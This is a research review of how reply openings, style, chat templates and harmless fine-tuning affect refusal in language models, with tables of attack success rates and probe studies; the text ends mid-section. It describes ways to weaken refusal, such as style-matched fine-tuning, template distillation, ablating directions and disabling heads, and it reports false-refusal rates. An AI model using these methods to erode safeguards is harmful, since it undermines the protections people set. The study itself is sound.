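$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{:t}) \right\rVert_F < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon} \qquad \text{for } t > t_c$$

The left side measures how much a small change in the weights would alter the model's predictions at position $t$. The constant $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the training signal from late positions vanishes, and nearly all of the signal comes from early positions. The researchers derive the same result for direct preference optimization.

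Real refusals are less predictable than the theorem assumes. When Lyu and colleagues measured the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 refusals, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5 instead of near 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$, so it guarantees no reduction. The researchers accept that their data support only a weaker version of the assumption. The theorem makes it plausible that the model learns less from later words, but it doesn't show how much less.

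*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signal from many terms of the loss. The two explanations are compatible, but neither makes shallow training inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess the request before replying, and the largest changes in that model came around the decision that ends the assessment.

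*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that shallow changes to refusal don't mean safety training teaches only style. To apologize in response to the right requests, the model still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in some way. This distinction has so little effect later in the reply because the changes are concentrated in the first few words. That concentration doesn't show whether the model distinguishes requests by their meaning or by triggers.

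### A full stop and a blank line

In at least one base model, the effect of a reply's opening depends on its punctuation. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started Olmo-3-7B's replies in various ways and let the model continue. They drew eight replies per XSTest prompt and had a classifier label each one for refusal and harmful content. The table gives percentages.

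| Opening of the reply | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3 | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| A full stop and a blank line, then "Okay," | 81.9 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

The last two openings use the same word and differ only in what comes before it. Replacing the space with a full stop and a blank line more than doubled the refusals of unsafe prompts and almost eliminated harmful replies. It also halved the false refusals, so the model did not just become more cautious. Starting with "I'm sorry" instead made the model refuse nearly everything, including about nine in ten of the safe prompts.

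Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the training data. The later part of Olmo's pretraining included many synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". After the full stop and blank line, the model tended to reason about the request before answering, and its replies averaged about 600 tokens. After the space, it often answered immediately, and its replies averaged about 140 tokens.

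The researchers showed that such a link comes from the training data in the case of mathematics. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the data and retrained the model. When its reply began with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken", the model then correctly answered 37.2% of problems in a standard maths test, up from 2.4% without the replacement. They did no comparable experiment on refusal, so the explanation for refusal rests on analogy with mathematics and on the similarity between the model's activations and those for its training texts.

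The effect of "Okay" is specific to Olmo. In the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the "Okay" opening with the blank line reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, while "I'm sorry" worked much as it did in Olmo. This fits the idea that an opening's effect depends on what followed it in the training text, since an apology almost always leads to a refusal but what follows "Okay" varies between datasets.

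A base model may already have been trained to refuse by its pretraining data. Olmo refused more than half of the unsafe prompts without help, and Wang and colleagues found stock refusal phrases in its pretraining data. Base models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama-2-7B, are therefore not a reliable guide to how newer ones behave before safety training.

### How uniform are refusals now?

The experiments on refusal statements used an apology followed by a reason, but the newest models usually no longer refuse that way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* covers 3,200 replies from 16 models to the same 200 harmful requests. The models declined in 77% of the replies. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B had their own stock sentences and also usually gave no reason.

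Newer models usually give a reason when they refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 87%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, whereas those from early 2026 apologised in 0% to 4%. A detector that looks for "I'm sorry" would therefore miss most refusals by the newest models.

Across all 16 models, 90% of refusals stated outright that the model would not do the task, and none hedged. GPT-5.3 offered to help with something else in 85% of its refusals. Only about 3% of refusals began with an explanation specific to the request. Most current refusals thus still put the statement of refusal before the rationale. In Kim and Kim's experiments, that order produced more false refusals than putting the statement after the rationale.

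These models do not necessarily have the same problem. They went through much longer training, some of it aimed at false refusals, and the 200 requests were all harmful. Some of the models can also reason before they reply, which could make the first visible word less important, but turning reasoning on barely changed how they refused. In the four models tested both ways, the share of requests they declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the wording features changed by 2 points on average.

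The wording also depends on the type of harm. Replies about suicide and self-harm contained the most sympathy and apology and condemned the request least often, though about 40% still did. So even when most refusals have the same structure, the model uses some of the request's content in writing them.

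## Why does fine-tuning on harmless text in one style weaken refusal?

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusal in general, and can also weaken it specifically for harmful requests that ask for the style of those examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of training on news stories was almost entirely specific to that style, while the effect of training on legal documents was almost entirely general. This matters because companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own harmless data, which may all be in one style.

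### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, and people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

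The model also learned to refuse from very few examples, though not reliably. Of the 1,000 training examples, 13 rejected some or all of a request. The trained model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied which words alignment training changes. At each position in a chat model's reply, they checked how highly the base version ranked the word the chat model had chosen. For Llama-2-7B, the chosen word was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time. Across the three pairs of models they compared, only 5% to 7% of words fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words that organise a reply, such as "However" and "Here", and words used in refusing, such as "cannot" and "sorry", but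 they also included the "1." that opens a list. The differences were largest near the start of the reply, as Qi and colleagues also found.

Refusals and lists therefore compete for the first few positions in a response. If the hypothesis is right, a small amount of harmless training could replace a refusal opening with a list opening without teaching the model anything harmful. Refusal should also weaken most for requests in the trained style, and a few examples should be enough to restore it.

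The superficial alignment hypothesis is probably too strong as a claim about all of alignment training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that models learned style and format from about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving with more examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have used the hypothesis to mean different things, such as that training needs few examples or that it changes few parameters. The predictions about refusal require only the narrower claim that whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its reply opens.

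### Lists and mathematics

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) gave the first evidence that some harmless formats are riskier than others in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They looked for the harmless examples that most weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found that many were lists or mathematics questions. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples of each kind from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0% to 13.0% after training on random examples, 39.4% after lists and 56.3% after mathematics.

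Lists could differ from other examples in subject as well as layout, so He and colleagues also rewrote the answers to the 100 random examples as lists. Training on these raised the ASR to 55.5%, compared with 13.0% for the original versions. The rewritten lists weakened refusal more than the real ones did. One possible reason is that a real list usually answers a request for a list, so the model can learn to write one when asked, while the rewritten examples teach it to start with "1." whatever the request.

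He et al. suggest that such training shifts the opening of a reply from an apology to a first step. They also compared how different examples push the model's weights. Lists pushed them slightly in the same direction as harmful examples did (a cosine similarity of 0.05), while random examples pushed them slightly the other way (−0.04). This similarity doesn't explain the effect of mathematics very well, because 100 GSM8K word problems raised the ASR to 41.0%, about as much as lists did, despite a similarity of only 0.01. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that GSM8K also substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful training data did.

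### Matching the training style to the request

The list experiment used AdvBench requests in their original wording, so it couldn't show whether training on lists is especially dangerous for requests that ask for lists. Xiao and colleagues, who had found that style wording raises ASR in most unmodified models, tested this. They took 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, excluding any that already involved lists or poems, and prepared six versions of each: the original wording, a version with the style wording removed, and versions that asked for a list or a poem at either the start or the end. GPT-4o wrote an answer to every version.

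Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these sets and tested it on the harmful requests from their benchmark comparison, rewritten in the same six styles. The attack success rate (ASR) rose for every combination of training and test styles, but it rose sharply when the two matched. The increase was prominent after less than half a pass through the data. Training on lists caused the largest overall increase, including for requests in other styles, while training on the original, varied wording caused the smallest. It made little difference whether the style wording came at the start or the end. In separate tests with news stories and legal documents, ASR also rose most when the training and test styles matched.

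Fine-tuning seems to have linked compliance with the kind of answer requested, not just with the phrase "Create a list to". After training on harmless requests with that phrase, ASR also rose for harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. It rose much less when the training and test requests shared the word "Create" but not the request for a list.

Replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones removed much of the increase. The instructions stayed the same, so mixtures with more plain examples also had fewer lists or poems. It is unclear whether the plain examples protect refusal or whether reducing the styled examples was enough.

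### Differences between models

Xiao and colleagues later trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six styles. The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests that matched the training style. These runs had no safety examples or other defence.

| Training and test style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
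| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Gemma appeared robust to training on lists, news and code, but it refused much less often after training on poems and legal documents. Its ASR on ordinary harmful requests also rose by 33.8 points after training on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions. A model's resistance to one kind of harmless data is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to others. The results cover only one model from each family, so it is unclear whether size or earlier training explains the differences.

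The starting rates also matter. A run with added safety examples cut Qwen's ASR on harmful requests that asked for Shakespearean English by 50.5 points, so Qwen must already have answered at least half of them, which left less room for an increase.

Larger datasets did not always weaken refusal more. Training on 52,000 Alpaca instructions raised the attack success rate (ASR) by only 4.8 points in Llama and lowered it by 0.3 in Gemma, while training on the smaller Dolly dataset raised it by 41.6 points in Llama.

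### How much of the loss is specific to the style?

The figures in the table combine the general loss of refusal with any extra loss in the trained style. To separate them, one can test the same fine-tuned model on the same harmful requests in their original wording. Let $\Delta_s$ be the change in ASR on requests in the training style $s$, and $\Delta_0$ the change on requests in their original wording:

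$$\Delta_s = \underbrace{\Delta_0}_{\text{general}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_s - \Delta_0)}_{\text{style-specific}}$$

Xiao and colleagues give both figures for two of the Llama-3.1-8B runs. The last column is the difference between them.

| Training style | Matching requests ($\Delta_s$) | Original wording ($\Delta_0$) | Style-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story | +34.2 | +0.8 | 33.4 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +52.3 | 4.4 |

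Training on legal documents caused the largest rise in ASR in the previous table, but hardly any of that rise was specific to legal style. Training on news barely changed refusal except when the request asked for a news story. Averaged over all six styles, ASR rose by only 1.6 points after news training, so it must have fallen for some of the other styles. A company that fine-tuned a model on news and tested it only with a standard benchmark would have missed the weaker refusal on requests for news stories.

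The subtraction is rough because ASR can't go above 100%, so a large general loss may hide a style-specific one, and because the original requests have styles of their own. The smaller experiment isolated the style-specific part more cleanly by keeping the test requests fixed and comparing a model trained on lists with one trained on plain versions of the same instructions. The rewritten lists from He and colleagues instead isolate the effect of the training data's style on the general loss.

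It is unclear why fine-tuning on legal documents weakened refusal so broadly, and the pattern may not hold for other models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, matched ASR rose by 6.3 points for news but only 1.3 points for legal documents.

### Distillation through the chat template

The chat template is also a format, and nearly every conversation uses it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the template matters in distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student trained on the harmless Dolly instructions, with equal weight on matching the reference answer and matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The text either included the template's marker tokens or omitted them all.

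The table gives each student's ASR on SORRY-Bench, as a percentage, before and after distillation.

| Student | Template in the test? | Before | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 35.2 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 19.9 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
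| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 44.9 | 57.7 | 54.1 |

In the ordinary chat format, distillation through the template weakened refusal more than distillation without it in all three students, and the result was the same on HarmBench. Distillation without the template also weakened refusal. It raised the students' ASR on SORRY-Bench by 13 to 21 points when the test omitted the template, but barely changed it when the test used the template, so the main test, which used the template, missed much of the damage.

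This fits the matched-style results, with two complications. After training with the template, Gemma's refusals weakened more outside the template than inside it. After training without the template, Llama showed the reverse of the expected pattern on HarmBench, with a rise of 17.6 points in the chat format and a fall of 2.1 points outside it.

Budathoki and colleagues report that Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% when both teacher and student used the template, 18.3% when only the student did, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. These figures suggest that the large loss of refusal needs both, although the paper concludes that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. A student whose format differs from its teacher's may also learn less from the teacher, which would leave refusal intact too.

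The same concern applies to training without the template, because those students improved less at following ordinary instructions. Mixing the formats helped only partly. Gemma's ASR was 38.9% when half of the examples had the template and 19.2% when none did.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that models stayed safer after supervised fine-tuning when developers left a safety instruction out of the fine-tuning prompts and added it at test time.

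### Refusal can collapse without a special style

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against an explanation based only on style. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised ASR on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the examples least likely to conflict with safety usually made the increase smaller, but ASR in Llama still exceeded 52% every time.

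These results seem to conflict with the news experiment, in which 10,000 examples barely changed ASR for ordinary harmful requests in the same Llama model. The training settings may explain much of the difference. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and went through the data five times instead of twice. The damage was also much smaller when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama's ASR was then 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. How aggressively a developer trains a model may therefore matter as much as the style of the data.

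Fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so a model can lose most of its refusals without losing much of its general knowledge.

Refusal was also easy to restore, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0%. Guo and colleagues checked that the repaired models still did well on knowledge tests, but these tests would not reveal false refusals in conversation.

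*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that fine-tuning on Dolly also made two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, substantially more harmful.

Changing the style of answers can also have very little effect on whether a model declines. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to give short, plain answers instead of long ones full of bullets and headings. Han tested the model on questions about people that the given text could not settle, so it should have declined to guess. It answered 0.8 percentage points more of these questions after style training than before, and 1.5 points fewer after training on the same prompts with the original long answers. Because the prompts were identical, the small difference between the two results came from the answers. The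 test measured declining to guess, which is not the same as refusing a harmful request.

### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Reinforcement learning may be less damaging. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning mathematics or coding from verifiable rewards maintained or improved the safety of Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts. Verifiable rewards depend on a program that checks whether each answer is right.

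They also give a theoretical reason. The training penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $s$ be the probability that a reply is safe, $g$ the probability that it solves the task, and $w = e^{g/\beta}$. For each prompt, the change in safety between the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the ideal trained model $\pi^*$ satisfies

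$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\right| \le \frac{\left|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

If safety and success are unrelated, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. However, the theorem treats each prompt separately. In a real network, training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses to answer harmful requests, which is how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. Because the theorem omits this effect, the case for reinforcement learning depends mainly on the experiments.

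Those experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the training method. The two supervised models in the comparison, OpenThinker and s1.1-32B, came from other developers and were trained on different data. A fairer test would start from one chat model and use the same problems for both methods. Cho and colleagues also did not vary style. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, so it may have no new style to copy, but rewarding lists could still teach it to open every reply with one.

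Safety training with reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive later fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet fine-tuning it on 100 harmless lists undid many of its refusals.

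## Does the model recognise harm that it does not refuse?

The signal for harm in a model's activations is partly distinct from the signal for refusal. Small open models often answer harmful requests even though their activations distinguish these requests from harmless ones. How often this happens is uncertain, because tools for reading activations can respond to a request's wording rather than its harmfulness.

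Whether a model recognises the harm in requests it fails to refuse affects how developers should fix it. If it doesn't recognise some kind of request as harmful, it needs training examples of that kind. If it recognises the harm but still answers, more examples of harmful requests in plain chat may not help much. Developers would instead need to train it to refuse in the settings where recognition doesn't lead to refusal.

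### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. It takes the activation $h$ at one layer and token and computes

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two sets of examples. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about harm. If the harmful examples also have their own phrasing, the probe may learn the phrasing.

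*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect harmful requests can fail on unfamiliar datasets. It tested probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of new requests from the datasets used in training, but only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two unfamiliar test sets. Probes on larger models did no better. A badly placed cut-off can't fully explain these failures, because one probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless requests in an unfamiliar set but none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

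To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded these harmless requests. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | Original requests | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, reworded |
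|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes classified most of the harmless requests as harmful until GPT-4o changed their structure. However, the test does not isolate the effect of structure. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and this produced some odd phrases that may still have hinted at the harmful version. Changing the structure probably also removed the odd phrasing.

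The models themselves did much better when asked directly whether a request was safe. Three of them correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and almost all of the ordinary harmless requests. The test was easy because the harmless requests did not sound alarming, but it shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that a model can't recognise harm.

Some probes generalise better. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes in *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), which were trained on different data, flagged at least 96% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, but also 23% to 36% of the safe prompts in XSTest. When other text surrounded a harmful request, a probe could miss the harm at the last token of the prompt but detect it at the tokens of the request. Taking the highest score from anywhere in the prompt doesn't solve this, because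 Doda found that it also flagged every safe prompt in XSTest.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Most studies of the refusal direction read activations at the end of the prompt, after the chat template's closing markers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared that position with the last token of the user's own request. The comparison gives two directions:

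$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{request}}^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{request}}^{\,\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \bar h_{\text{template}}^{\,\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{template}}^{\,\text{accepted}}$$

A model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases, because the model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. Its mistakes are more informative. In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, when the model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the last token of the request was closer to those of refused harmful requests. By the end of the chat template, it was closer to those of accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern, with hidden states closer to those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the request and to those of refused harmful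 requests at the end of the template.

Alarming words are a common cause of false refusals, so the results on false refusals make it less likely that the first position encodes only such words. Other features of phrasing could still contribute. The result also depends on which token is read, since no neighbouring position showed the same pattern for harm.

Steering provides causal evidence. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them, but so did adding the refusal direction. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The same direction therefore produced a refusal in one setting and an affirmative answer in the other, as expected if it changes the model's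 internal estimate of harm.

Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer to harmless requests at "No", which the researchers take as a sign that the model's judgement of harm had not changed. This part of the argument is weaker. A reader commenting on the LessWrong summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction seems to elicit words with a refusing sense, which in this test meant "No". But "No" was also the correct answer for harmless requests, so steering towards that word would leave the answer unchanged whatever the model's judgement. For harmful requests, the same steering changed "Certainly" to "No", which fits the idea that it affects the choice of words.

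The harm signal also appears to survive when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal for harm. They built a classifier from this signal and tested it on harmful requests that the models had failed to refuse. For requests reworded as persuasion, the classifier was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 had apparently recognised the harm in most of these requests, even though it answered them.

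*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by another method. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, many of which have a recognisable meaning. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found some features for particular kinds of harm and others for refusal. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features and lowered the probability of starting a refusal by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by only 0.06 and 0.04.

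Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. Refusal can still depend on harm despite this low similarity, because later layers can turn a signal on one direction into a signal on another. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in the late layers. It also found separate directions in five model families, and extended the analysis to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

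Some recognition of harm seems to develop before safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on a model family with public training checkpoints, found that harm directions from late in pretraining could modestly steer the finished chat model, though directions from after pretraining worked much better. Safety training may strengthen an existing signal and connect it to refusal, which would help explain why Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore refusal after fine-tuning on harmless data.

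Models also represent different kinds of harm differently. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compared the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use in a Qwen and a Llama model, and found them almost unrelated in most layers. Noise does not explain this result, because two directions for the same risk, computed from separate halves of the data, had a similarity of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. A model that recognises harmful content well could therefore still be poor at recognising harmful actions.

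### Several directions for refusal

Refusal is also more varied than one direction suggests. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime, while others involved requests that were incomplete, that the model could not fulfil, or that treated it as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

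Each direction produced its own kind of refusal. Steering along the direction for humanising requests made the model stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests made it say briefly that it was confused. Directions from SORRY-Bench produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. Refusal rates, however, were similar for most directions. This is unsurprising at the main steering strengths, where the models refused almost everything, including harmless requests. But the researchers report that the trade-off between correct and false refusals was also much the same across directions at weaker strengths.

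The differences were clearer when the researchers removed directions. In Gemma, removing a direction from any single category undid at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed test, while removing one computed from all 11 categories undid 81.1%. The paper also reports that removing a safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% it gives for one such direction in Gemma. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to explain the pattern and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features specific to particular styles or subjects.

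A study that tracks only one refusal direction can miss other kinds of refusal. If a new format lowers activation along a safety direction, the model might still refuse by saying that it doesn't understand the request or lacks the right tool.

### Harm or alarming words?

Most harmful requests in test sets contain alarming words, so a high refusal rate doesn't show whether a model responds to the harm or to the words. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied the two independently, using harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and were grouped by whether they contained words from a fixed list of trigger words. The harmless requests with alarming words came from XSTest, and those without came from Alpaca. The main experiment, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, used 120 requests in each of the four groups.

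Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B because Qwen refused every harmful request, so alarming words could not raise its refusal rate. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused and the average score from a probe for harm in Qwen, where 1 means harmful.

| Requests | Qwen2.5-1.5B: refused | SmolLM2-1.7B: refused | Qwen2.5-1.5B: harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100 | 66 | 0.98 |
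| Harmful, without them | 100 | 59 | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59 | 12 | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without them | 8 | not given | 0.04 |

SmolLM2 refused harmful requests without alarming words about five times as often as harmless requests with them. In a logistic regression of refusal on harm and alarming words, SmolLM2's weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words, which multiply the odds of refusal by about 17 and 1.7. Qwen's weights were 5.12 and 2.20. When a model refuses every harmful request, the weight for harm has no upper limit, so the 5.12 depends on how the regression was fitted.

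The seven-percentage-point gap between SmolLM2's two harmful groups may be due to chance. Kwon calls it a real but small effect, but with 120 requests in each group it would amount to about eight refusals, well within the normal variation between samples. The groups also contained different requests, rather than the same requests with and without trigger words, and some requests without listed trigger words may still have sounded alarming.

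Alarming words clearly matter more for harmless requests. Qwen refused 59% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain such words, and 8% of the Alpaca prompts. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the words, because the two datasets differ in other ways too. The probe gave the XSTest prompts a low harm score on average, so many of the false refusals probably occurred without a strong harm signal.

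An earlier version of the analysis used XSTest alone and found that the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the harm direction in the deep layers. Kwon first took this to mean that refusal depended on something separate from harm. But the mismatches between harm and refusal in XSTest are mainly false refusals, where the model refuses a harmless prompt that sounds alarming, so the supposed refusal direction partly encoded alarming words. The crossed design added harmful requests without such words. If refusal depended on the words and not on harm, models should have answered most of these requests, but Qwen refused them all, and Kwon withdrew the earlier claim.

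This evidence comes from one researcher's work on two very small models. The probe's scores also depend on phrasing, averaging 0.97 for AdvBench requests but only 0.49 for XSTest's unsafe prompts. Training the probe on a second source of harmful requests made it more sensitive to harm, but raised the share of safe XSTest prompts it wrongly flagged from 12% to 64%. The refusal rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the probe.

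### How format can still matter

Kwon's evidence that refusal depends mostly on harm comes from plain requests in which only alarming words were varied. Kwon did not test formats, personas or languages. Harm can dominate the decision on plain requests even though demanding a single-letter answer or providing a tool can change refusal a lot, because a format can weaken the link between harm and refusal.

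If a format halved SmolLM2's weight for harm, from 2.83 to about 1.42, and changed nothing else, the refusal rate for harmful requests without alarming words would fall from 59% to about 26%. The model would answer most of these requests even though harm would still have more than twice the weight of alarming words.

Rodríguez and colleagues observed that models with tools needed a stronger harm signal before they refused. JSON tool descriptions and a compliant persona might also weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing, without making the harm harder to recognise.

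It is still unclear why the readings were low in multiple choice. Epifantsev and colleagues build on the separation of harm and refusal, but they measured only the refusal direction. Llama-3.1-8B may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it without preparing to refuse. The questions were also milder than typical harmful requests, since a reference set of harmful prompts had a similarity of 0.34 with the refusal direction, about three times that of the open-ended questions. Measuring the harm direction in both formats would help distinguish between the two explanations.

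Style can also interfere earlier, when the model is interpreting the request. Small models often went off topic in reply to respelled requests, even though they could identify those requests in a comprehension test. A weak link between recognising harm and refusing doesn't explain these off-topic replies.

### Models that reason before replying

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which creates more opportunity for the signal to be lost. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal probe's score through this text. In several poorly aligned models, including versions of Qwen-7B and Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the template markers that close it. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

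The markers are not enough to cause the drop by themselves, because they also follow harmless reasoning without causing one. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, and disabling some of these could bring the attack success rate below 10%. The probe's high score before the drop may partly reflect a harmful topic as well as an intention to refuse, because the probe was trained on refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones.

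Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that removing the refusal direction increased harmful answers less reliably than in ordinary chat models and somewhat damaged general ability. In the distilled models, a slight difference in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. A probe applied only to the prompt would miss a decision made at that point.

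## How can the effect of style on refusal be measured?

To measure the effect of style on refusal, researchers need both harmful and harmless requests, written in the same set of styles. If they test only harmful requests, they can't distinguish a model that has become more willing to answer everything from one that has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Matched requests

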